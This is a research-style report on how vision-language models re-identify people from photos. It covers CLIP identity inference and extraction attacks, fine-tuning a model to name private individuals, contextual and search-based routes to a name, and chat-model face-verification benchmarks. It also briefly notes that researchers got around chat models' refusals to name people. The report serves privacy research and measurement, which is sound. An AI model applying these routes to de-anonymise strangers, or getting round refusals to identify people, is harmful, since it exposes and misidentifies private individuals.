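# Re-identifying people through image and text association in vision-language models

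## What does it mean for a model to identify someone from an image?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that learns from images and text together. It can score how well a sentence fits a photograph, describe the scene, or answer a question about it. Companies build these models for image search, captioning and general-purpose assistants, mostly without intending to recognise individuals. But much of the training material comes from the public web, where photographs of people often appear beside their names. A model trained on this material will therefore learn to connect some people's faces with their names.

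Privacy researchers use "re-identification" to mean linking data that has no name attached, such as a photo of a stranger, to a particular person. A vision-language model can do this by recognizing a face from its training data, though that is probably not the most likely way it would identify most people.

### Two kinds of model

An image-text matching model scores how well a text fits an image but does not generate text. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (Radford, Kim et al., 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length.

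Training uses large batches, which in CLIP's case contain 32,768 image-text pairs each. It adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other 32,767 captions. Nobody labels the faces, but if a caption names the person in the photo, the name helps distinguish that caption from the others in the batch, so linking the name to whatever visual features appear with it reduces the training loss.

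The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If u is the embedding of the image and v the embedding of the caption, then

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a better fit. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) explain in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* that to choose among several captions, one multiplies each similarity by a scaling factor and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities adding up to one.

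In this example, such a model receives a photo and three captions. The names in the captions and the similarities below are invented, and the scaling factor is 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues set for CLIP.

| Caption | Photo of Clara Whitmore: similarity | Probability | Photo of a woman not on the list: similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of Clara Whitmore" | 0.27 | 95% | 0.205 | 48% |
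| "A photo of Helen Ashdown" | 0.24 | 5% | 0.201 | 32% |
| "A photo of Ruth Pembury" | 0.22 | under 1% | 0.196 | 20% |

In the first case, the model has apparently learned something about Clara Whitmore. In the second, her name still ranks first because the probabilities must add up to one whether or not the right name is on the list. A top-ranked caption is therefore weak evidence without a further check, such as a minimum score or agreement across many photos.

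Names also give clues to a person's sex and origin. If the other two captions had named men, the model could have picked Clara Whitmore for any woman. *Multi-modal Identity Extraction* (Webster and Furon, 2025) raises this problem with small lists of candidates, where a model may choose the right name only because the other names don't fit the ethnicity the person appears to have. Webster and Furon addressed this by adding far more names, up to about a million from English Wikipedia.

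*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang et al., 2024) describes a common way to build a chat model that answers questions about images. Developers train a mapping from the output of an existing image encoder to the input of an existing language model, which takes relatively little compute. BLIP-2, an open captioning model, uses CLIP's image encoder and a small connecting network for the mapping. The language model then takes the image features as part of its input and writes an answer piece by piece, as it would for a written question.

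A chat model doesn't need a list of candidates, since it can produce any name it can spell. It can also read a shop sign in the image and reason about it. But it sometimes invents names. Webster and Furon found enough made-up names in chat models' answers that they used CLIP to filter every suggestion. A chat model's answer also lacks the score that an image-text matching model would give.

### Identification, verification and the rest

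Identification picks one person out of many, answering the question "Who is this?" Verification determines whether two images show the same person, which doesn't require a name. Attribute inference deduces facts about a person. *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models (2026)* cites earlier studies in which models inferred people's occupation, location or affiliations from innocuous-looking images. Facts such as someone's home town and employer can be sensitive on their own, and enough of them will single a person out.

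Usage outside the research literature is looser. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, found no universally accepted definition of facial recognition. Narrow definitions cover only verification and identification, while broad ones also include age estimation and emotion detection. European law's definition of biometric data matches neither kind.

"Re-identification" has two meanings. In computer vision, person re-identification means finding the same individual again in footage from another camera, often by build and clothing. An operator can follow someone in a red coat across a railway station this way without learning who they are. In the privacy sense, which this report uses, re-identification means establishing who the person is. *MultiPriv (2025)*, a benchmark of privacy risks in vision-language models, tests an intermediate step called "identity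 linkage", in which a model has to recognize that scattered images, documents and contextual clues belong to one individual. Once these are linked, a name on any one of them identifies the person they all belong to.

Researchers who study training data also distinguish identity inference from identity extraction. Identity inference uses a person's name and photos to test whether the model was trained on that person's data. Identity extraction tries to recover the name from the photos alone. Extraction is harder, and it is closer to what a stranger would want to do after photographing someone they don't know.

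### One holiday photo, four routes

A photo might show Clara Whitmore, a schoolteacher, at a café table on a harbour front. A ferry and a street sign are behind her, and a cloth bag with the name of her school hangs from her chair. The file has no caption, and the person who has it has never met her.

The first route is a link between appearance and name that the model learned in training. When the stranger asks a chat model who the woman is, it may give her name if the training data paired her face with it often enough. This is plausible for a film star but much less so for a teacher with a handful of pictures online. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) tested CLIP and found that the share of correct names rose steeply with the number of photos of a person in a web-derived collection. Little-known people can still be identified, however. *DP^2-VL* (2026) describes an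 attack in which a malicious user takes a private person's photos, writes descriptions that reveal who the person is, and trains an existing model further on both. The model can then give the person's name, along with details of their property and relationships, to anyone who shows it another picture of them.

Contextual inference does not require any earlier trace of Clara Whitmore. The street sign and the ferry identify the harbour, and the bag identifies the school, even if her face is blurred. Current models are good at working out where a photo was taken. *VeilLens* (Li, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, placed 40.2% of unprotected test photos within half a kilometre of their true location. A location alone does not give a name, but a town and an employer may cut the candidates from millions to a few dozen, and a legible name badge would then identify her.

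In comparison, the user supplies the name and the model only checks whether two photos show the same person. For example, the stranger finds a staff portrait labelled "Clara Whitmore", uploads it with the holiday photo and asks whether both show the same woman. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tests open chat models on this task, using pairs of photos from standard face datasets. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the easiest of these datasets, the best chat model was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a dedicated face-recognition model and 50% for guessing. Licence terms kept commercial models out of the test, and the open models were small by today's standards, so the 93.3% figure is a poor guide to what the strongest current systems can do.

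When a chat model uses outside search to identify someone, a tool supplies the name. A model with web access might run a reverse image search on the photo, or search the web for "teachers" and the school's name, and then read the answer off a page. Whether this works depends as much on what the search provider allows as on what the model learned. Webster and Furon note that Google's reverse image search now usually responds to a photo of a face with a notice that results for people are limited.

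In practice the routes combine. The bag leads to the school, a search leads to the staff page, and a comparison confirms the match. It still matters which routes led to the identification, because the defences differ. Deleting Clara Whitmore from the training data, for example, would not have stopped any of those three steps.

It is hard to tell from a model's answer how it identified someone. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao et al., 2026) replaced the face of the public figure in famous photographs with a synthetic one and asked 36 models who was in the picture. Six of the models named the original person at least half the time, and the worst did so in 72.7% of responses. The name must have come from the model's memory of the rest of the photograph, such as the pose, the setting and the other people. Failure to see the difference between the faces explains only part of the problem. Shown the face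 region alone, the open model Kimi K3 could tell the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases, yet in those same cases it judged the full edited photo authentic 63.6% of the time. A correct name for a celebrity in a well-known picture is therefore poor evidence that a model recognised the face, although a model would have no such memory of a holiday snapshot.

### How a face-recognition system differs

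A dedicated face-recognition system detects a face and uses a neural network to turn it into a biometric template (also called an embedding), a numerical record made for recognising that face again. A comparator then scores the new template against a gallery of templates from people the operator has already enrolled by name. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), many systems return a ranked list of candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. With the best algorithms and a sufficiently clear face image, 99.9% of searches find the right entry in a government database of 12 million people in under a second.

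No vision-language model comes near that, but the dedicated system is more limited in one respect. It cannot name Clara Whitmore if she is not in the gallery, and it cannot read the text on her bag. However, its operator knows exactly who is enrolled and can remove a person by deleting an entry. An association stored in a vision-language model is spread across the network's numerical weights, so there is no entry to delete, and the developer may not know that the association exists.

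Face recognition and vision-language models have started to overlap. Rubab and colleagues used a single linear formula to convert templates from ordinary face-recognition models into CLIP embeddings, then scored them against a list of 500 celebrity names. The best combination ranked the correct name first 63% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing, without any enrolled photos of the people in the test. *Inserting Faces inside Captions* (Tevissen, 2024) used a captioning model alongside a separate face-identification system and a small database of 100 people. A product built this way can put the correct name in a caption even if the vision-language model itself has learned nothing about the person.

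### Counting the errors

A test might use photos of 1,000 people. The training data linked names to faces for 100 of them but not for the other 900. For each photo, the model may name the person or decline.

- Of the 100 people in the training data, it names 60 correctly and 5 wrongly, and declines on 35. The true-positive rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- Of the 900 strangers, it names 45 anyway. The false-positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%.
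- It has given 110 names in total, of which 60 are right. Precision, the share of the names given that are correct, is about 55%.

Nearly half the names are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, because strangers outnumber everyone else. With 9,900 strangers instead of 900 and the same two rates, the model would give 495 of them a name, and precision would drop to about 11%. Almost anyone who photographs a passer-by is in this second situation, and the errors harm the people who are given the wrong name.

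*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) defines two error rates for verification. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the decision threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

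Results also depend heavily on whether a test includes strangers. In a closed-set test, the right name is always on the list and the model only has to rank it first. An open-set test adds people who are not on the list, and the model must reject them. Rubab and colleagues ran CLIP both ways on the same collection of celebrity photos. It named 88.7% correctly in the closed-set test, but only 55.5% in the open-set test, where it was allowed to name at most 1% of the people missing from the list. Webster and Furon use a similar standard for their attacks, counting how many names they can recover while keeping 99.5% of the names given correct.

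## Do image-text matching models know which name belongs to which face?

CLIP-style models trained on web data link the faces of many well-known people to their names, well enough that researchers can recover thousands of names with few mistakes. It is much less clear how far this extends to people who aren't famous, or how much a positive result proves about any one person.

Most of the evidence comes from Hintersdorf and colleagues' study of identity inference and Webster and Furon's study of identity extraction.

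### Testing for a known name

Hintersdorf and colleagues designed a six-step test that requires no access to the model's internals, only the ability to send it images and captions and see how well they match.

1. The tester collects up to 30 photos of the person.
2. The tester draws up a list of 1,000 candidate names. One is the person's real name, and the others combine common American first and last names.
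3. The tester puts every name into 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of X", "actor X" and "X at a gala".
4. For each photo and each template, the model scores all 1,000 captions, and the tester notes which name scores highest.
5. Within each template, the name that comes top for the most photos wins.
6. If the real name wins in at least one of the 21 templates, the tester concludes that the model's training data included the person.

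S is the number of templates in which the real name wins, and the result is positive if S is at least a threshold τ. Hintersdorf and colleagues set τ to 1.

This test is more lenient than it may sound. Hintersdorf and colleagues call step 5 a majority vote, but a name only needs more votes than any other name to win. If the model's guesses are scattered, a name can win a template with a handful of the 30 photos. The real name also gets 21 chances to win.

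To check the test, the researchers needed to know who was in the training data. They first used models trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million image-text pairs with searchable captions. They searched the captions for 507 actors and found all of them, then searched for 18 European actors they expected to be missing and found ten. For the experiment, they kept 144 people who appeared fewer than 300 times each, plus the eight who didn't appear at all. With 30 photos per person, the test detected more than 69% of the 144 on each of three models and flagged none of the eight. On the largest model, it detected about three in five of the people with only 25 to 50 pictures in the dataset.

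The second experiment was better controlled. Hintersdorf and colleagues started with Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of 2.8 million image-caption pairs whose creators had replaced the names in captions with general words such as "actor". They picked 200 celebrities who seemed to be largely absent from its images, added named photos of 100 of them, and trained 18 models. The models differed in architecture and in the number of named photos per person, which ranged from 1 to 75.

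The test detected over 95% of the people added with 75 pairs each, and about two in three of those added with ten. With a single pair, it still detected 24.9% on one model, a ViT-B/32, compared with a false-positive rate below 1.8% in the 75-pair experiments.

So a model can learn a name from one captioned photo. But this model saw that photo 50 times, once in each pass through the dataset, and LAION-400M is over 140 times larger than CC3M. The 24.9% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone with one captioned photo on the web.

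### How many false positives?

Hintersdorf and colleagues put a lot of weight on how rarely their test flags someone who wasn't in the training data. On LAION-400M, that claim rests on eight people. If the test wrongly flags a share p of absent people, the chance that it flags none of eight is

(1 − p)⁸

This probability stays above 5% until p reaches about 31%, so zero errors out of eight is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-positive rate as high as 31%. The researchers repeated the test 20 times, but with different photos of the same eight people, so the repeats give little evidence about anyone else. The CC3M experiment is more informative because it had 100 absent people, although two errors in 100 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

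They also argue that false positives are very unlikely in principle, but their calculation wrongly treats each photo as an independent guess. A model guessing at random among 1,000 names picks the right one with probability 1/1000, so they put the chance of it doing so on all k photos at (1/1000)^k, which is tiny even for k = 3. The guesses aren't independent because photos of one person show the same face, age, sex and skin colour. If something about a woman's looks leads the model to choose "Helen Ashdown" for one photo, it will probably do the same for the next.

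If all the photos lead to the same guess, the chance of a false positive is 1 in 1,000 for each template, however many photos there are. With 21 templates, it could be as high as about 2%. Hintersdorf and colleagues observed false-positive rates up to roughly that level on CC3M, where no errors would be expected if the guesses were independent. These estimates also assume that every name is equally likely, which is wrong if some names on the list fit the person's apparent background better than others.

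Webster and Furon reran the test on a much larger scale. They used VGGFace2, a face dataset of about 8,000 people, and models trained on LAION-2B, a successor to LAION-400M with about two billion pairs. About 7,000 of the people counted as present in the training data and about 1,000 as absent. They raised τ until only a chosen share of the absent people were wrongly classified as present, instead of fixing it at 1.

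At a false-positive rate of 1%, the original method detected between 44.6% and 55.4% of the people in the training data, depending on the model. At 0.25%, it detected only 13.5% to 21.4%. Replacing the 999 false names with about a million names from English Wikipedia raised detection at this lower rate to between 25.1% and 36.4%, even with just ten photos per person. Webster and Furon think the longer list helps because it avoids the problem described earlier, where the right name can rank first by default on a short list.

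These numbers are rough too, since 0.25% of 1,000 people is two or three. The labels are also imperfect. Webster and Furon counted people as present if their name occurred more than ten times in the captions, so someone named five times would count as absent. Given the CC3M results, the model may have learned some of the people counted as false positives, so the test may be somewhat better than the retest suggests. Still, a tester who wants very few false positives has to accept missing most of the people who are present.

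### Recovering a name from photos alone

Webster and Furon's main contribution is an attack for someone who doesn't know the person's name. In its first version, extraction by selection, the attacker has photos of the person and a list of about a million names. As before, the model picks the best name for each photo. The attacker then counts how often the model picks each name.

The simplest rule would be to accept the most frequent name if its frequency is high enough. Webster and Furon found that this goes wrong when several names do well at once, typically because they share a first or last name. They therefore also look at the runner-up. If f₁ is the frequency of the leading name and f₂ that of the second, they accept the leading name only if

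f₁ / f₂ > τ

and otherwise give no answer. A high threshold gives fewer names but makes more of them correct. The table shows what share of people they could name with this rule at two levels of precision, using either all the photos in VGGFace2 (several hundred per person on average) or ten.

| Model | Training data | 99.5% precision, all photos | 99.5% precision, ten photos | 95% precision, all photos | 95% precision, ten photos |
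|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | LAION-2B | 32.5% | 18.7% | 47.4% | 41.7% |
| ViT-B-32 | LAION-2B | 23.2% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 34.2% |
| EVA-E-14 | LAION-2B | 21.8% | 0.03% | 44.3% | 41.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | DataComp | 16.5% | 5.1% | 29.8% | 25.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | LAION-2B | 15.9% | 1.4% | 41.8% | 34.1% |
| ViT-L-14 | DataComp | 1.9% | 1.0% | 24.9% | 13.2% |
| ViT-H-14 | LAION-2B | 0.7% | 0.6% | 38.6% | 30.0% |

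The most exposed model revealed about a third of the names with one error in 200, and the least exposed revealed fewer than one in 100. Size doesn't explain the difference. ViT-B-32 is the smallest model in the table but the second most exposed, while the much larger ViT-H-14 is the least exposed.

The model in the bottom row still poses a privacy risk, because at 95% precision it yields 38.6% of the names, not far behind the leading model. It has learned many names, but a few of its most confident answers are wrong, and a single wrong name among the first 199 is enough to put it below 99.5% precision. A few mislabelled people in the test set would have the same effect. Similarly, the drop with ten photos is large at 99.5% precision but mostly modest at 95%, which suggests that extra photos mainly help the attacker weed out the last few errors.

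In the second version, extraction by generation, the attacker doesn't need a list that contains the right name. For each person, Webster and Furon fine-tuned a small open language model, Mistral-7B, to write captions that CLIP would score highly for 50 photos of that person and poorly for photos of 100 other people. Over 50 rounds of training, the captions became more relevant and often included the right profession before the right name. For the American politician John Kerry, early captions described other American politicians.

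They then mixed the generated names with 10,000 others and ran the selection attack on the combined list. The extra names made the results more precise, because a made-up name easily ranks first on a short list. Out of 4,000 people, the right name appeared in the captions for 9% to 13%, and the attack recovered 5% to 8% at 95% precision. This is much worse than selection, and it only works if the language model can generate the right name. The best commercial chat models suggested the right name far more often.

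### Models trained on blurred faces

If models learn names from captioned faces, blurring the faces before training should prevent it. The download tool for DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, blurs faces by default.

*DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports a manual test of its face detector on 3,293 images. In 90.5% of the images with faces, the detector found every clearly visible face. The paper considers this good enough and finds that blurring faces barely affected models' performance on ordinary tasks.

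At this scale, however, a miss rate of just under 10% leaves many faces unblurred. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random sample of 12.8 million pairs and estimated that the detector had missed at least 100 million images of real faces in the full dataset. They also looked at 139 images that showed a face and came with a full name and the person's religion, race or sexual orientation. Only 119 had the annotations that trigger blurring. Anyone who downloads the dataset can also turn the blurring off, and blurring doesn't remove names from the captions.

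The DataComp models in the table were trained with face blurring on, but Webster and Furon could still extract names from them. To find out what the models were relying on, they altered the test photos, which were loose crops showing the head and a little of its surroundings. In one variant they cropped tightly to the face, and in the other they kept the original crop but heavily blurred the face. The figures below are the shares of people named at 95% precision.

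| Model | Faces blurred in training? | Original photo | Tight crop of the face | Face heavily blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | No | 44.78% | 25.91% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L-14 | Yes | 36.25% | 2.11% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B-16 | Yes | 6.14% | 6.14% | 0.51% |

(ViT-L-14 scored only 24.9% in the main comparison, so the set-up was evidently different, and these figures are best compared with each other.)

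In the middle row, where the hair, neck and background were removed, ViT-L-14 lost nearly all of its correct names, but ViT-G-14 kept more than half. Blurring during training thus seems to have weakened the link between the name and the face itself, leaving ViT-L-14 more dependent on what surrounds the face.

But ViT-L-14 named almost nobody from heavily blurred test photos, which look most like its training photos. If it had learned names only from the surroundings of blurred faces, it should have done well on them. The most likely explanation is that it learned partly from faces the detector missed, and needs some of the face and some of the surroundings together to name someone.

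If a person had 300 photos in the dataset, about 28 would stay unblurred at DataComp's measured miss rate, and 25 to 50 photos were enough for Hintersdorf and colleagues to detect most people in a smaller dataset. The estimate of 28 could be too high for portraits, because the detector found the central face in every image of a separate test set, so the misses may be mostly faces in crowds or at odd angles.

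This reading calls for some caution. A tight crop changes the scale and framing of a photo as well as removing the background, so a model may do worse simply because the result looks unfamiliar. The heavy blur covers most of a photo that showed little except a head, so it hardly tests what a model could do with a full scene. ViT-B-16's identical scores for the original and the tight crop are also odd, as one would expect at least a small difference. Webster and Furon conclude that the blurring was probably too weak, and their results support this but don't show that thorough blurring would fail.

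### Is this only about celebrities?

The people tested so far have mostly been public figures. Hintersdorf and colleagues deliberately avoided private individuals, for ethical reasons and because they needed many photos of each person. Webster and Furon point out that the actors in that study were largely white Americans. About a quarter of the people in VGGFace2 are not white, but they too have hundreds of photos online. Lists of names from Wikipedia also leave out private individuals, such as schoolteachers.

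The closest thing to a replication is a 2026 study by Rubab and colleagues, which also used photos of celebrities. It tested three models on 150 people at a time, with a list of 500 names to choose from. CLIP scored highest with the 88.7% reported earlier, followed by MetaCLIP, a similar model that Meta trained on a different web collection, at 70.1%, and Google's SigLIP at 47.0%. In the stricter open-set test, CLIP again scored highest with 55.5%, against 35.5% for MetaCLIP and 21.0% for SigLIP. Webster and Furon note that SigLIP's developers removed personally identifiable information, which might explain part of the gap, but SigLIP also differs in its training data and training method. The study confirms the main finding on models and photos that neither earlier study used, though it isn't a strict replication because nobody checked who was in the training data.

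Rubab and colleagues also grouped people by how many photos they have in Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection of news photos. CLIP named 87.1% of those with more than 50 photos and 16.0% of those with one. Even the people with one photo had been in the news, so the rate is presumably lower for private people.

Work on image generators, which produce a face from a name, suggests the same. *NAMESAKES* (2026) pairs the names and faces of more than a thousand public figures, ranked by Wikipedia page views. The generators it covers reproduce some people's real faces but invent plausible faces for unfamiliar names.

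This doesn't mean that private people are safe. Hong and colleagues found private people in the training data with their names attached, including a high-school student whose name and photo came from a news article about a queer event. There is very little evidence on how often models retain such links, and measuring this directly would raise the same ethical problem that led researchers to choose celebrities.

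The test photos may also be in the training data, since the face datasets and the training images both come from the web. A model that was trained on the same photo and caption might match the picture as a whole without having learned the face. This probably accounts for some of the high scores for celebrities.

Test photos that also appear in the training data can't fully explain the results, however. In the CC3M experiment with one training photo per person, at most one of the 30 test photos would normally be the same picture, and one photo rarely decides a vote among 30. ViT-G-14 also kept over half of its correct names when the photos were cropped to only the face. Testing only with photos taken after the model's training data was collected would avoid this overlap.

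### Can such a test prove what a model was trained on?

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that people could use the test as evidence in court to show that a company trained on their photos without consent, and to demand deletion. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that tests of this general kind can't serve as proof of training.

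They argue that accusing a company fairly requires knowing the false-positive rate, meaning how likely the same result would be if the company had trained the same model without the data in question. Measuring this would require retraining the model many times without that data, which is impossible for an outsider and very expensive for anyone. Researchers instead run the test on other people who weren't in the training data, which is easier.

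But a test that is reliable for other people can still be unreliable for the accuser. Suppose the web contains photos of a different Clara Whitmore who looks like the teacher. The model would link the teacher's face to her name even though it was never trained on a picture of her. Checking a thousand other people who are absent from the training data would not reveal this error.

Zhang and colleagues do describe a case in which the error rate is known. Suppose that someone draws an item x at random from a set X before publishing it, and that the choice affects nothing else in the training data. Afterwards they rank all the items in X by how familiar each seems to the model, and claim a match if x is among the top k. For a model that never trained on x,

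false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of items in the set. The proof is short. Whatever the model is like, only k items can occupy the top k places, and a randomly drawn item has at most a k/|X| chance of being one of them.

The identity test closely resembles this, with 1,000 names as the set and k = 1. Webster and Furon defend it by arguing roughly that a face reveals little about a name, so a model that has never come across the person should pick more or less at random among names of the same cultural background. I think this reply is partly fair, and it makes names a better subject for such tests than ordinary prose, which a model can often predict without having seen it. But parents don't choose names at random, so the bound doesn't strictly apply. It is most reliable for extraction from a very long list. Even if someone's looks narrowed a million names to a thousand,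 a guess would be right only 0.1% of the time.

A test for whether a record was in a model's training data can come out positive when the model saw only a near-copy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested a language model on news articles that were missing from its training data although near-copies of them were present. A standard membership test with a 1% false-positive rate flagged 99.7% of these articles. Near-copies can also hide the effect of an individual image. Adding eight altered versions of a picture to an image classifier's training data cut the success of a test for the original from 0.55 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Liu and colleagues could tell very reliably whether the language model had seen *some* version of an article.

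A positive identity test is decent evidence that a model learned from some material connecting a person's name with their face. It can't show that the material included a particular photo or came from a particular website. The result might be enough to support a request that a company look into its data, but not a photographer's claim that the company copied a portrait.

More recent work on language models makes individual accusations look even harder to justify. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, concludes that for most documents the error rate at any useful threshold is too high to accuse anyone. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes selecting a set of items while controlling what share of the set is wrong, rather than judging each item separately. Medical researchers do much the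 same when they test thousands of genes at once. An auditor with a list of 10,000 people could use an approach like this to estimate how many of them a model has learned, but couldn't tell any one of them whether they were among the errors.

For an individual, the soundest test is probably one planned in advance. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing a "canary", a random marker that would not otherwise appear in the training data. Someone could post portraits under a pseudonym drawn at random from 1,000 invented ones. A later model that had not trained on those portraits would have at most a 0.1% chance of ranking that pseudonym first for new photos of the person, provided that nobody else had started using the name. This method doesn't work for photos that are already online under a real name.

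## How well can chat models name or match people?

Chat models released in 2024 could name many public figures from a single photo. Open models have been much less reliable at telling whether two photos show the same person, a task that dedicated face-recognition systems do almost perfectly. Both findings come mostly from photos of celebrities, and the models probably do worse on everyone else.

### Naming from one photo

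Webster and Furon used chat models to generate candidate names for their extraction attack. They showed each model one photo of each of 4,000 people from VGGFace2, with little visible besides the head, and asked for about ten names. They counted a name as correct if it differed from the true one by at most one character, such as a missing apostrophe in "O'Donnell".

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Pixtral-12B refused simple requests to name people, so the researchers had to work around these refusals. The results therefore better reflect what the models had learned than what an ordinary user would have got from them.

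| Model | Right name among about ten | Recovered at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.8% | 13.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 8.4% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o's 52.5% counts everyone whose correct name appeared anywhere in its list of ten, so its first-answer accuracy could be any figure up to 52.5%. It gave ten names for each of 4,000 people, or 40,000 in total, and about 2,100 of those names were right, which is one in 19.

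The last column is lower because an attacker doesn't know which of the ten suggested names is correct. Webster and Furon used CLIP to choose one with the selection method described earlier, and at 95% precision GPT-4o's share fell to 22.3%, or about 890 people. This step discards a correct name if CLIP never learned the person's face, or if another name scores nearly as well.

The CLIP filter removed 58% of GPT-4o's correct names, but only 41% to 43% of those from the other three models. This is most likely because GPT-4o could identify more of the obscure people in the set, whom CLIP couldn't identify well enough to confirm. If so, the 22.3% partly reflects CLIP's limits, and a better filter would have kept more names. But precision would be below 95% in a test that included many passers-by.

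All four models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, but newer models don't always recognise more faces. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested which celebrities several open models could recognise. InternVL3.5, which is newer than any model in the table, failed on most of them. In the paper's pilot tests, models also recognised East Asian male celebrities more consistently than celebrities from other groups, such as African men. Which faces a model recognises may therefore depend more on whose captioned photos its developers collected than on its general capability.

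### Matching two photos

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel benchmarked 27 open chat models on face verification, using six sets of 6,000 photo pairs. Half of the pairs showed the same person twice. The model saw both photos and had to answer yes or no to whether they showed the same person. The table compares Qwen2-VL-7B, the chat model with the best average, with IResNet-50, a dedicated face-recognition network.

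| Dataset | What differs between the photos | Qwen2-VL-7B | IResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Everyday variation | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| CFP, frontal pairs | Little, as both faces look ahead | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| CFP, profile pairs | One face is in profile | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| CPLFW | Pose | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| CALFW | Age | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| AgeDB-30 | Age, by 30 years | 66.0% | 98.3% |
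| Average | | 81.1% | 97.3% |

Even on the first dataset, where the gap looks small, the chat model made about 400 mistakes in 6,000 pairs, while the dedicated network made about ten. Ageing caused the most trouble. A version of IResNet-50 trained only on synthetic faces still averaged 92.8%, well ahead of every chat model.

A third of the chat models averaged within half a percentage point of 50%, the score expected from guessing. LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored exactly 50.00% on all six datasets, presumably because it gave the same answer for every pair.

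Larger models weren't reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70.3%, below the 7-billion version's 76.6%, and both scored lower than the older Qwen2-VL-7B. Additional training on faces helped a little. FaceLLM-8B, a version of InternVL3 fine-tuned for face analysis, averaged 74.0%, compared with 72.1% for the original.

These datasets contain many well-known people, which is a problem because a model that recognises an actor in both photos can answer yes without comparing the faces closely. It couldn't do this for someone who isn't well known, such as a schoolteacher.

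An experiment by Shahgir and colleagues comes close to testing this. The model sees one face and has to find the same person among four others, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some of the people were celebrities the model could already recognise, and the rest were faces invented by an image generator. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used a generator to make new pictures of both groups in different poses and lighting. They used only East Asian men so that the model couldn't pick out the match by sex or ethnicity.

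All five models in the comparison did better on the people they knew:

- Qwen3VL-8B matched 83.9% of familiar faces and 65.7% of unfamiliar ones.
- Qwen3VL-2B, a smaller version, matched 77.1% and 41.1%.
- Gemma3-12B matched 50.4% and 36.5%.

Shahgir and colleagues think that when a model has a name for something, it uses that name as a shortcut for matching. Their evidence is that models became much better at matching unfamiliar shapes after learning made-up names for them.

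The evidence is weaker for faces. The researchers also compared the models' internal features, without asking for an answer in words. For Qwen3VL-8B, this method picked the right face 92.8% of the time for celebrities and 74.1% for invented people, a gap about as large as before. The invented faces may simply have been harder to tell apart, although the internal features could also have contained traces of the name. Either way, scores on celebrity photos probably overstate how well a chat model would match two photos of someone who was not in its training data.

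### Moving the threshold

Öztürk and colleagues had nine open models, each with two to eight billion parameters, rate from 0 to 100 how likely two photos were to show the same person. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a score lets the user trade false matches against missed ones. The researchers excluded one model because it only ever produced two different scores.

With scores, a tester can look for the threshold τ* at which the false match rate (FMR) equals the false non-match rate (FNMR):

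equal error rate = FMR(τ*) = FNMR(τ*)

An equal error rate of 8.5% means that, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the model accepts 85 of every 1,000 different-person pairs as matches and rejects 85 of every 1,000 same-person pairs. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

The study used two datasets, IJB-C and Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW). IJB-C often has many photos and video frames of each person, so the researchers had the model score every combination of images and averaged the scores. On IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B had the lowest equal error rate, at 5.1%, followed by Qwen2-VL-7B at 8.5%. On RFW, the same two models had equal error rates of 29.5% and 34.4%.

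Öztürk and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of images per person, which averaged about 20 in IJB-C and fewer than four in RFW. Averaging over many images removes noise, but the RFW pairs must also be harder in some other way. In the yes-or-no benchmark, which used single pairs throughout, Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 93.3% of pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and only 67.8% of pairs from RFW.

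A single error rate can make a model look more useful than it is. Suppose someone compares a photo of Clara Whitmore with portraits of all 80 staff at her school. Qwen2-VL-7B, with a threshold that accepts 10% of wrong pairs, would return about eight false matches. It would have a 93% chance of also matching Whitmore if it did as well as on IJB-C, but only a 13% chance if it did as badly as on RFW. A threshold that accepts 0.1% of wrong pairs would remove nearly all the false matches, but at that threshold the model missed about three-quarters of the true matches even on IJB-C.

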